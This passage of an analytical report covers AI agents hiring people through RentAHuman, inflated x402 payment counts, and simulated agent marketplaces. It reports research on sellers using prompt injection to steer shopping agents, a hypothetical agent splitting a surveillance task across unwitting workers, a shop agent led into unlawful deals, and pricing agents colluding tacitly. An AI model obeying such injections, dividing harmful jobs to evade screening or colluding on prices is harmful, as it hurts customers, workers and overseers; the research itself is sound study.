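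The sample is also small. One mistake among about 250 harmless listings is an error rate of 0.4 per cent, but with so few listings, the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent. A platform might wrongly block 40 of every 10,000 harmless listings, or it might block more than 200. A fairer test would apply the same rules, unchanged, to a later month's listings. People would then label the flagged listings and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which had been flagged.

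The rule that flags listings with many places at a low price caught 34 of the 51 abusive listings. A requester could avoid it by posting ten listings for ten workers each instead of one for a hundred. The wording rules are just as easy to avoid, and an agent can keep rewriting a rejected listing until it passes.

RentAHuman hardly needed automatic rules at first. After the launch week, requesters posted about 10 to 15 listings a day, and one person spending five minutes on each could have read them all in about an hour. But an account that posts every 28 seconds could add 3,000 listings a day. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend limiting how quickly each account can post and requiring human approval for riskier jobs, which would keep the number of listings low enough for a small team to read. Y Combinator lists three people on RentAHuman's team.

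### Why a worker cannot judge a divided job

Screening one listing at a time fails when a requester divides a harmful job into harmless parts. In a hypothetical from a Jurist commentary, someone tells an agent to find out a private person's daily routine. The agent divides the task into small observations and assigns each to a different worker. No worker follows anyone, and only the agent and the person instructing it see all the answers together.

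Being more careful would not help workers much. Suppose one in every thousand listings asking whether a building is open is part of a harmful plan and reads exactly like the rest. A worker who reads one closely still has no reason to think the risk is higher than one in a thousand. Refusing all such jobs would mean turning down 999 honest ones to avoid one harmful one. Asking about the purpose helps only if the requester answers truthfully.

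Other parties can see more of the job.

| Party | What it can see | Why it may miss the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | One listing | The other parts go to other people |
| Platform | Every listing from an account, the replies and the payments | The requester uses several accounts or several sites |
| Company running the agent's model | The instructions and the agent's planning | The operator runs a downloaded model instead, or hides the purpose |
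| Payment company | Who paid and how much | Payments don't show what the work was for |
| Principal or operator | The original goal and the agent's records | They want the harm, or never read the records |

The company running the model may be the only outsider to see the plan before the agent posts anything. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says the company monitors use of its models and may suspend customers who break its rules. However, Anthropic would have to recognise the plan among a very large number of ordinary conversations, and it has no control over other companies' models.

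The platform is usually in the best position to act because it can compare listings and remove them. If it searched for jobs about the same person or address, regardless of who posted them, it could find a plan split across several accounts. It would have to keep a sensitive index of addresses to do this, and it would still miss parts posted on other sites.

Even a party that sees every part of a task may not know its purpose. Seven of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as information gathering were jobs to phone a public library, all posted by one automated system. The system might have been preparing a deception or keeping a directory up to date. A platform that found such a group could hold the listings and ask the account's owner for an explanation. It seems reasonable to require that explanation before any worker is hired for a job about a private person or a home.

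An agent with a broad goal may also post a harmful job that its principal, though honest, never considered. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that MCP software should block high-risk kinds of job until a person approves them. This would catch an agent's mistake before a worker saw the listing, but it would not stop a principal who intended the harm.

### What workers have to prove

Workers on RentAHuman may also have to give up some privacy to prove they did the job. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied what listings demanded on 31 May. Searches returned 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779. Two people coded each listing for 13 requirements, and a third resolved their disagreements.

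Of the 779 listings, 48.5 per cent required physical action, 37.1 per cent a photo, 30.9 per cent proof of identity and 24.4 per cent the use of an outside account. Work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion was required in 19.4 per cent. "Proof of identity" means anything that identifies the individual worker, not only a passport. The study's figures combine what the task required with what proving it required. For example, an errand requires physical action however the worker proves it was done.

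YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 and called scores of 4 and 5 "severe". A listing's most exposing requirement sets a starting score of up to 4, and the listing gains a point for each of three conditions: more than one kind of evidence, physical action combined with proof or repeated checks, and public posting or account use. By this measure, 56.2 per cent of listings were severe.

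The word "severe" is stronger than the scale justifies. A listing that asks someone to water a tree, send a photo and write a sentence confirming it is done would be severe with 4 points: 2 for the photo, 1 for the physical action and 1 for the second kind of evidence. YeckehZaare chose the scale without asking workers what they minded, and says the list of requirements is more informative than the score. The severe listings contained 154 different combinations of requirements.

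The study found no confirmed difference between agents and humans in how often their listings were severe. Of the 72 listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 58.3 per cent were severe, compared with 55.9 per cent of the 676 labelled human. The two groups may still differ, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names and the results are compatible with agents having anywhere from about half to about twice the humans' odds of posting a severe listing. The labels are also unverified.

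A larger difference was that 75.0 per cent of listings with an agent label required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3 per cent of those labelled human. But YeckehZaare chose this comparison after looking at the data and treats the result as something to test on new data. Much of the gap also came from research fieldwork, which was far more common among the agents' listings.

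### Unpaid time, rejected work and appeals

The advertised pay for a job leaves out the time spent getting it. Suppose a job pays *P* dollars for *t* hours' work, a worker sends *n* applications of *a* hours each for every job won, and requesters pay for a share *q* of finished jobs. The worker's real hourly pay is

*q* × *P* / (*t* + *n* × *a*).

The median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's data was $25 per worker, and the median listing had 29 applications. If a $25 job takes 45 minutes, it pays about $33 an hour before counting unpaid jobs and time spent applying. With one place for 29 equally likely applicants, a worker has to apply 29 times on average to get a job. If each application takes three minutes and one finished job in ten goes unpaid, the worker earns an average of $22.50 for 2.2 hours, or about $10 an hour. Actual hourly pay was probably lower, because many listings never hired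 anyone.

Crowdworkers had the same problem on Mechanical Turk before Amazon closed it. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) covers 2,676 workers who had done 3.8 million tasks. Their median pay was about $2 an hour, counting time spent on searching, rejected work and tasks they gave up. Only 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

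Rejections also reduced workers' access to future jobs, because many requesters accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. A worker with 970 approvals out of 1,000 tasks had a rate of 97 per cent. If one careless requester then rejected a batch of 25, the rate fell to 94.6 per cent and the worker no longer qualified for those jobs.

On RentAHuman, a requester may get the work without hiring anyone. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application and paid nothing. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no places filled. The evidence is weak because requesters could close a listing by hand for other reasons, but the platform should be able to check its payment records.

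Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, where Mechanical Turk workers rated requesters on communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. A browser add-on showed the ratings next to the requester's tasks, but the ratings could not help workers recover their pay. A similar tool for RentAHuman would have to track account IDs, because one account had already used three names. A bad requester could still open a new account.

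Four remedies would have the platform do more to protect workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that RentAHuman automatically show workers whether a listing came through the website, an API key or MCP, which the platform already knows. This would cost little and be more reliable than letting requesters describe themselves, but it would not tell workers whether a job was safe or would pay. A worker chasing a payment would benefit more from the verified name of the agent's principal.

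**Locked escrow.** Mehta and Deshkumar also propose preventing requesters from cancelling payment once workers have applied. This would be unworkable if taken literally, because one listing attracted 7,815 applications. It would make more sense to lock the money when the requester chooses a worker, and to ban listings that ask applicants to do the task first. If the requester does not respond to the proof by a deadline, the platform should release the pay. An agent can look at a photo within minutes, so its deadline can be short.

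**Reasons for rejection.** Having to explain every rejection may deter a person from rejecting work unfairly, but a language model can easily generate a plausible excuse. The explanation should therefore identify which published condition the worker failed to meet. The platform also needs to keep the original listing and the proof so that someone can check the claim.

A person with the power to release the money has to hear appeals, or the agent that rejected the work will reject the complaint too. A 15-minute review at $20 an hour costs $5, which is affordable for a $25 job but not for a $1 one. For very small jobs, the platform could instead look for requesters who reject unusually many workers, and pay everyone affected if it finds a pattern.

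Locked escrow and a human contact would probably help workers most, because they affect whether people get paid. Neither study tested any of the four remedies.

### Whether labour law reaches these jobs

Workers' legal protection depends largely on whether they count as employees. Jurist's commentary describes how courts have disagreed over drivers who find work through apps. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their fares and routes. In January 2026, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers.

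According to the commentary, an agent's exact instructions make the worker more likely to count as an employee, because they leave little room for judgement. This argument is plausible for someone who takes instructions from the same agent every day, but much weaker for someone who sets their own rate and spends ten minutes on a single errand. A court would also have to decide whether the employer was the platform or the agent's principal, since the agent has no legal personality and could not be the employer itself.

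The European Union's Platform Work Directive puts duties on platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a country is late, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, so an overseer has to check the national law in each country where people do the work.

The directive applies to work done in the EU regardless of where the platform is based, which would include the jobs in Budapest and Porto. It defines a digital labour platform as a natural or legal person that organises paid work electronically at a customer's request, using automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A site that only displays advertisements does not qualify. RentAHuman could say that it only introduces people, but it also handles bookings, holds the pay and sets up the exchange of proof for money. Whether this counts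 as organising work is debatable.

A platform covered by the directive has several duties that resemble the remedies above.

- A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.
- If an automated system takes or supports a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons.
- Workers can discuss such decisions with a human contact and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
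- The platform must give workers a private way to communicate with one another, which Turkopticon's users had to arrange for themselves.

Most of these rights also cover the self-employed. Under the directive, a person is legally presumed to be a platform's employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

These rules are hard to apply when the requester's own agent manages the worker. The presumption concerns the relationship between the worker and the platform. If the agent writes the instructions and judges the photos, the platform can argue that it controls very little. It can also argue that it owes the worker no written reasons for a rejection, because the decision was made by the agent and not by one of its own systems. National lawmakers could close this gap by holding a platform that withholds escrowed pay responsible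 for the decision, no matter whose software made it.

Software already manages some physical work that no AI agent requested. AlgorithmWatch's *Platform work regulation is failing cleaners* reports that most online cleaning services calculate the length of a booking from the size of the premises entered by the client. Because the platform runs the software and sets the terms, it is easier to say who owes the cleaner an explanation than when an agent requests the work.

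In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, decided to prepare a binding convention on platform work that would apply beyond Europe, along with a non-binding recommendation. They scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after two have done so. Even if members adopted the convention that June, it would not normally bind any country before mid-2027. The 2025 draft defined a platform as a legal or natural person, so it would cover the company running a marketplace but not an AI agent.

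If agents hired people through smart contracts that nobody ran, there might be no platform in either sense. A website that displayed the jobs might qualify if it also organised the work. Otherwise, the worker would have to find the agent's principal, perhaps from only a wallet address, and rely on ordinary employment or contract law.

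## Measuring how much of the trade is real

Overseers deciding whether agents' trade needs new rules will want to know how much of it there is. Published figures suggest opposite trends. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, September 2026) reported that volume on x402 had fallen 93 per cent during the year. A month later, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on the Base blockchain, and described the field as rapidly maturing. Both figures can be true because the Chainalysis count is a running total, which doesn't fall when volume does. Neither figure shows how many of the payments were sales.

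### Why a count of payments misleads

Anyone can open two wallets and pay one from the other. The money comes straight back, and on x402 the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling, Zhou and colleagues counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, worth $44,121,384, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They estimated that the fees for all of them came to about $355,583. Per payment, that is

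$44,121,384 / 136,708,672 ≈ $0.32 in value

$355,583 / 136,708,672 ≈ $0.0026 in fees.

Someone can therefore add a million payments to the count by sending the same few dollars back and forth, while a facilitator spends about $2,600 on fees. The fees may be even lower, because a larger sample put the total across all payments at $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per payment.

There are reasons to inflate x402 payment counts. The website x402scan ranks services by the number of payments they complete, and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens cite x402's payment counts. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the daily count fell by about 684,000. The drop is consistent with free payments having inflated the count, but some large operators were winding down at about the same time, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

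The usual signs of fake trading don't help much for spotting it among AI agents. Investigators of cryptocurrency exchanges look for identical amounts, activity at all hours and payments at fixed intervals. An honest agent that buys a one-cent price update every minute shows all of these. One wallet funding hundreds of others isn't suspicious in itself either, since companies that manage wallets for their customers' agents often fund them from a single account.

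### How Ling and colleagues sorted the payments

No payment on Base carries an x402 label, because the agent and the website exchange the request and the price quote outside the blockchain. The USDC contract marks transfers that the payer authorised with a signature, but other software uses such transfers too. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million of them on Base, worth $772 million. They kept only those submitted by 30 known facilitators, which they took from two independently maintained lists. This removed 2.5 per cent of the transfers but 94 per cent of the value.

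The researchers then worked out which wallets belonged together. For each wallet that received many payments, they looked up who had funded the payers. If the payers' money came from a funder that dealt almost entirely with that group, they placed the funder, the payers and the recipient in one cluster. They also linked batches of wallets whose addresses ended in the same improbable pattern. They did not treat a shared exchange as a link, so two strangers who had both withdrawn money from Binance stayed separate. This makes the rule more cautious than the one used to flag reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries.

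The researchers then checked whether each payment had reached anyone outside the payer's cluster. In a real sale, money moves from a buyer to a seller, and no step of an x402 payment sends the seller's earnings back to whoever funded the buyer. The test therefore works even when the payments are regular or repetitive.

The largest cluster belonged to an operator called lnpay. A single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and these wallets made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet, nearly a quarter of all the payments on Base. The central wallet took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 to the funder, leaving $6,917.

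The study sorts payments into three groups.

| Group | Share of payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million | $0.82 |
| Internal: payer and recipient were in one cluster, but some money left it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | $0.09 |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | $12.8 million | $0.63 |

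Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The internal group is less certain, because in some clusters shared funding is the only evidence of a link. If all the payments in those clusters were between independent parties, the fictitious and internal groups together would fall from 84.98 to 72.38 per cent of the total number of payments.

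The rapid growth of late 2025 came from fewer wallets making many more payments each. Between October and December, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920.

### Why the estimate runs from $187,861 to $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade was at most $20.3 million, the total they could not show to be fictitious. The lower figure, $187,861, counts only unattributed payments to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. The upper figure is 108 times the lower one.

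A gap this wide makes it hard to judge what oversight is worth. Over a year, the two figures would come to about $26 million and $245,000. A supervisory team costing $1 million a year might be reasonable for the larger market, but that is about four times the value of all the trade in the smaller one.

The $20.3 million has three parts, and different records would settle each.

| Part | Value | What an overseer would need to know |
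|---|---|---|
| Unattributed payments to listed sellers | $0.19 million | Whether buyers and sellers have ties that the funding trail does not reveal |
| Unattributed payments to other recipients | $12.65 million | Who the recipients are, and whether they delivered anything |
| Internal payments | $7.42 million | Whether outside customers paid for the activity |

Most of the uncertainty concerns recipients missing from the catalogue. Some may be private services with no reason to advertise, and others may be ordinary wallets that sell nothing. Facilitators' customer records could identify some of them, and sellers' logs could show what they delivered. A catalogue listing is also weak evidence that a recipient does much business. The 25,163 entries for Base led to only 811 recipient wallets, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Two recipients accounted for 77 per cent of the entries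 and earned about $2,234 between them.

Internal payments may be legitimate bookkeeping. A company might charge its customers by card, give each customer's agent a wallet, and record what the agents use as payments among wallets it controls. Ling and colleagues compare this to a payment processor's internal ledger, which nobody would count as merchant sales. Citing lnpay's product page, they give it as an example of a company that runs wallets for customers' agents, so real customers may be behind some of its 31.6 million payments. An auditor could check by comparing customers' deposits with blockchain activity.

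Even the lower figure, $187,861, may include money that sellers paid themselves. An operator could fund its buyers' wallets through an exchange, and the clustering rule would then count those buyers as independent.

The method also does not prove that any payment came from an AI, because a language model, a scheduled script and a person testing a website can all sign the same authorisation. To study behaviour, the researchers had seven people label a sample of 500 paying wallets. Statistical models trained on those labels classed 88 per cent of the payers in the unattributed group as behaving like fake ones. The researchers were right to leave this result out of their limits, since the labellers may have mistaken ordinary agents for fakes.

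Wallets that paid listed services were mostly active at certain hours of the day, while those in the fictitious group paid at an almost constant rate day and night. This suggests that people's working hours shape much of the genuine demand. Payment timing would be a poor test of any single wallet, though, because an honest agent may also make payments all night.

### A few facilitators submit most payments

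Coinbase submitted 63.5 per cent of the x402 payments on Base in the study, PayAI 17.2 per cent and Daydreams 8.6 per cent. This concentration is easy to miss because facilitators submit payments from many wallets. A common measure of concentration sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Treating each of the 129 submitting wallets as a separate firm gives a score of 292, which suggests a competitive market. Grouping the wallets by facilitator gives about 4,400.

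The leaders differ between blockchains. Dexter submitted 68 per cent of the payments on Solana. Across all blockchains, Ling, Chen and colleagues put the combined share of Coinbase, Dexter and PayAI at 71 per cent in May 2026.

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, describes a similar pattern on Base in the summer. Twenty wallets submitted nine of every ten payments, and all had received their money from the same source in matching instalments. Bitquery could not tell who owned the wallets.

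This concentration helps an overseer because, although nobody runs x402, a request to three companies would cover 89 per cent of the payments in the Base study. The companies may also know who their customers are, which the blockchain does not show. However, a facilitator that wants to appear popular has little reason to look for fake payments, so an overseer should specify how to count them and should check a sample.

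### Other counts from 2026

a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* warns that most of the figures in circulation "are noise", although it also describes real products, such as web scraping from Firecrawl at one cent a query. As Ling and colleagues note, the trackers it compared differed by a factor of ten over the same 30 days.

Later counts differ just as much. Besides Bitquery's, they include the "Web4" study by Jin and colleagues, a report by Visa and the data firm Artemis, summarised in Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, and an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs by Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*

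| Count | Coverage | What it leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to about 3 August 2026 | Nothing on grounds of self-dealing | 11.6 million payments, $639,049 |
| Visa and Artemis | Several blockchains, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Payments identified as fake or as tests | 109.6 million payments, $15.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | Self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million out of $52.7 million |
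| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | Nothing from the headline total | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion |

The largest total, from Bitquery, is the least useful because it includes every signed transfer of USDC, whether or not a known x402 facilitator submitted it. Bitquery explains that 88 per cent of the money went through one contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. Its much smaller figure for agents also needs caution, because Bitquery first gives $57,000 as the amount agents spent on Base and Polygon together, but later on the same page attributes that sum to a single series of one-cent payments on Polygon.

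Base seems to have few regular sellers. Jin and colleagues found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers there, and took this as a sign of an active market with many sellers. But in Bitquery's data for roughly the same period, 79,301 of the 80,642 wallets that received a payment in July received fewer than ten, and under 5 per cent of those received anything in August. About 1,300 wallets received ten or more payments, and roughly three-quarters of these were still trading.

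One pair of wallets also distorts the payment count. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that paid a single recipient 13.2 million times in the 52 days to 5 September, or about 254,000 times a day. If the wallet paid at a steady rate, it could account for around 40 per cent of the payments in the Web4 study.

The Web4 study by Jin and colleagues also counted 386,665 registrations under ERC-8004, but its figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. It found 40,591 registrations on Base in August, fewer than the 50,985 that Xiong and colleagues had counted there in May. Of 605 sampled wallets linked to agents that offered services, 445 had sent a transaction in 2026, but this does not prove that agents started those transactions.

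Visa paid for the Visa–Artemis report and sells payment services to this market, but the report's total is among the lower estimates. Visa describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", but $15.0 million divided by 109.6 million payments is about 14 cents. Perhaps the typical payment is that small and a few large ones raise the average. The report's filter also seems lenient, because Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million payments on Base, the busiest blockchain, that left the payer's cluster. Many of the 109.6 million were therefore probably between linked wallets. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher figure from the same partners, $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets responsible for some 90 per cent of the spending.

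Hodge goes further than the others by estimating how much of the trade comes from agents, using two tests. The looser test counts wallets whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also requires activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller. Of the $25.6 million, about $1.9 million (7.5 per cent) passed the looser test and about $154,000 (0.6 per cent) passed the stricter one.

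Both tests can reject real trade or accept fake trade. An agent that always buys the same one-cent service fails both, as Hodge acknowledges. A fake buyer can pass the looser test by varying its prices, and the wallet that made 13.2 million payments to one recipient used 183,820 different prices. The screening before the tests requires ten buyers, which would not by itself exclude a cluster like lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets.

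Independent trade over x402 seems to have come to no more than a few tens of millions of dollars in its first sixteen months, and agents may have made only a small part of it. These counts exclude agents that pay by card or shop through a user's own account, so they do not measure the whole agent economy.

### What to ask for instead of payment counts

The most useful figure would be sellers' revenue, minus refunds and rebates, from unrelated buyers, meaning people and companies with no ownership or funding tie to the seller. For lnpay's cluster, an overseer would start with the $6,917 that did not return to the funder and add whatever outside customers had paid the company by other means. Facilitators and wallet companies could report totals without naming customers. They should state how they decided that a buyer was unrelated, because a weak rule would count most of the internal payments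 as outside revenue.

An overseer should also ask how many principals are active. The 337 wallets in lnpay's cluster could belong to one principal or to hundreds of customers, and the 4,000 wallets in the Visa–Artemis figure are just as ambiguous. Companies that verify customers can count principals directly. A single test purchase costs almost nothing, so it would make sense to count only principals who have bought from at least two unrelated sellers in more than one month. Where nobody verifies customers, clusters of wallets are the best substitute, but give only a rough estimate.

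Disputed payments would help to show whether buyers are getting what they paid for, but plain x402 has no dispute procedure, so the blockchain usually has no record of disputes. One exception is a checkout contract on Base that holds payments in escrow. According to Bitquery, it completed 168,413 payments in August and refunded 70, or about 4 in every 10,000. Bitquery concludes that buyers were keeping what they bought. The low rate could also mean that buyers did not know how to complain, or that some of them owned the business they were buying from. An overseer should therefore ask for the number of complaints as well as refunds, and count only sales to unrelated buyers, because a party that trades with itself has no reason to ask for a refund.

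## Testing how agents bargain and whether they collude

A payment record shows what an agent bought but not the offers it turned down. Judging the agent's choices requires knowing every offer it had, which is easiest in a simulated market where researchers have set all the prices. Before an agent handles real money, developers can use simulations to test how well it chooses, whether sellers can manipulate it and how it fares against stronger agents. They can also check whether agents that set prices end up charging more than competition would allow.

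### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace that Microsoft researchers built with a colleague at Arizona State University. Each customer had an assistant agent, which could search for businesses, message them and pay. Each business had a service agent, which answered questions and proposed orders. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses for two markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

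One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant could search by menu but had to message restaurants to learn the rest. The researchers scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. *V* is what the customer would gain from a complete order, set at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. A complete order at $10 then scores 12, and a $9 order at a restaurant without the required live music scores −9.

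The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. In a more realistic test, assistants wrote their own queries and paged through the results ten at a time. The proprietary models still beat a simple rule that ignored amenities and bought from the cheapest business with the right menu, but they did not beat a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. The open models' scores fell much more when search was poor.

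Raising the number of results shown to agents from three to a hundred lowered the total score by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. A marketplace could help such agents by showing them fewer results, but this would give more power to whoever ranks the results.

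### Tests of manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented thousands of happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two other versions of the text used prompt injection to steer assistants towards the business.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two of the open models, injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These texts were fixed, but a real seller could keep rewriting a description until it worked. Plain false claims also succeeded against AP2 shopping agents, which is a reason to be cautious about the good results.

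*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring in money how much a cue influences an agent's choice. If an agent is equally likely to choose a $10 item and an identical $11 item with a "bestseller" badge, the badge is worth $1 to the seller. This measure is more useful to an overseer than a pass-or-fail result because it shows how much a seller could overcharge.

Agents that sell can also be manipulated. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. With newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices before quoting them, the shop largely stopped losing money. But staff could still talk the agent into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which US law bans, until an employee pointed this out. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer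 for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving money away. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

### The advantage of answering first

In the Microsoft study, assistants chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The gap was smallest in the contractor market with GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

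These ratios compare early offers with late ones and don't measure whether agents choose a fast seller over a better one. A related test of list order used three identical businesses. If the competing proposals were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first, but the customer does lose when a better offer arrives later. Suppose three sellers' prices are spread evenly at random between $8 and $12. An agent that always takes the first offer pays $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the lowest pays $9. A seller who knows it will answer first can also charge the first agent $12.

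Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test on newer models. Three studies from September and October 2026 tested related behaviors and found mixed results.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, showing each choice in both orders. Five small or older models picked the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, whatever it offered. The others, including GPT-5.4, based their choices on the hotels themselves. But *PriceBench* tested list order, which had hardly affected the stronger models in the Microsoft study either. *A Cue's Hidden Price* still found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a simulated market also influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side, especially the larger GPT agents. Newer models may therefore still favour whoever answers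 first.

A marketplace can reduce the problem without waiting for better models. It could hold all offers for 30 seconds and then release them together in random order, so that a seller gains nothing by answering in one second instead of twenty. A principal could also use ordinary software to collect at least three offers before passing any to the model.

Agents that compare offers properly may still choose differently. Kireyev found that, given the same hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The more expensive rooms were often better, so neither choice is wrong in itself. But a principal who names only a city and a minimum star rating leaves the model to trade off price against quality. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 valued an extra point in a hotel's review score almost five times as highly as GPT-5.4 did, so switching to a cheaper version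 of a model can change what the agent buys.

### When one side has a better agent

In December 2025, Anthropic tested whether people lose out when a weaker model bargains for them. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted items and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

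Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone in two runs, including the one whose deals were carried out. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Many items sold in several runs, so the researchers could compare the prices each model got for them.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
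|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The price differences were 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for the same broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

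Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the evidence from people's rankings is weaker. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Some may therefore have noticed, but they were comparing the runs side by side, which a customer in a real market could not do.

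The sample was small and self-selected. The participants all worked at the company that made the models, and trading with colleagues probably made the bargaining gentler. The completed deals were also not a random sample, so the price effects may be overstated. Nobody lost money by having a Haiku agent, because the run that counted used only Opus.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, worry that small disadvantages will add up as agents negotiate far more often than people do. Someone who spent $5,000 a year through an agent that paid 12 per cent too much would lose about $540 a year, even if no single deal looked unfair. A marketplace could check for this by copying Anthropic's method of replaying a sample of negotiations with the two sides' models swapped and comparing the prices. Customer satisfaction surveys would probably not reveal the loss.

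### How two sellers can reach high prices without agreeing

So far the agents have bargained over single sales. When the same sellers compete repeatedly, their agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply. Many of the experiments use the same formula for demand, in which the share of possible customers who buy from the first seller is

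*q*₁ = *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither seller. The table shows what each seller would earn from 100 possible customers.

| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22 each |
| Both charge $1.80 | 41 each | $33 each |
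| One charges $1.61, the other $1.80 | 60 and 28 | $36 and $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 each | $34 each |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither seller could earn more if it alone changed its price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92.

If both charge $1.80, either could cut its price to $1.61 and earn about $4 more that day. But if the rival responds by going down to $1.47 and staying there, both then earn about $10 less every day than before. Let *H* be the daily profit at the high price, *D* the profit on the day of the cut and *L* the profit after retaliation. A price cut does not pay if

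*δ* ≥ (*D* − *H*) / (*D* − *L*)

where *δ* is how much the seller values a dollar of profit tomorrow compared with a dollar today. With the figures above, the right-hand side is about 0.26. A seller who values tomorrow's dollar at more than 26 cents therefore does better to leave the price at $1.80, provided it expects retaliation. Neither seller has to propose anything, because each can see the other's prices.

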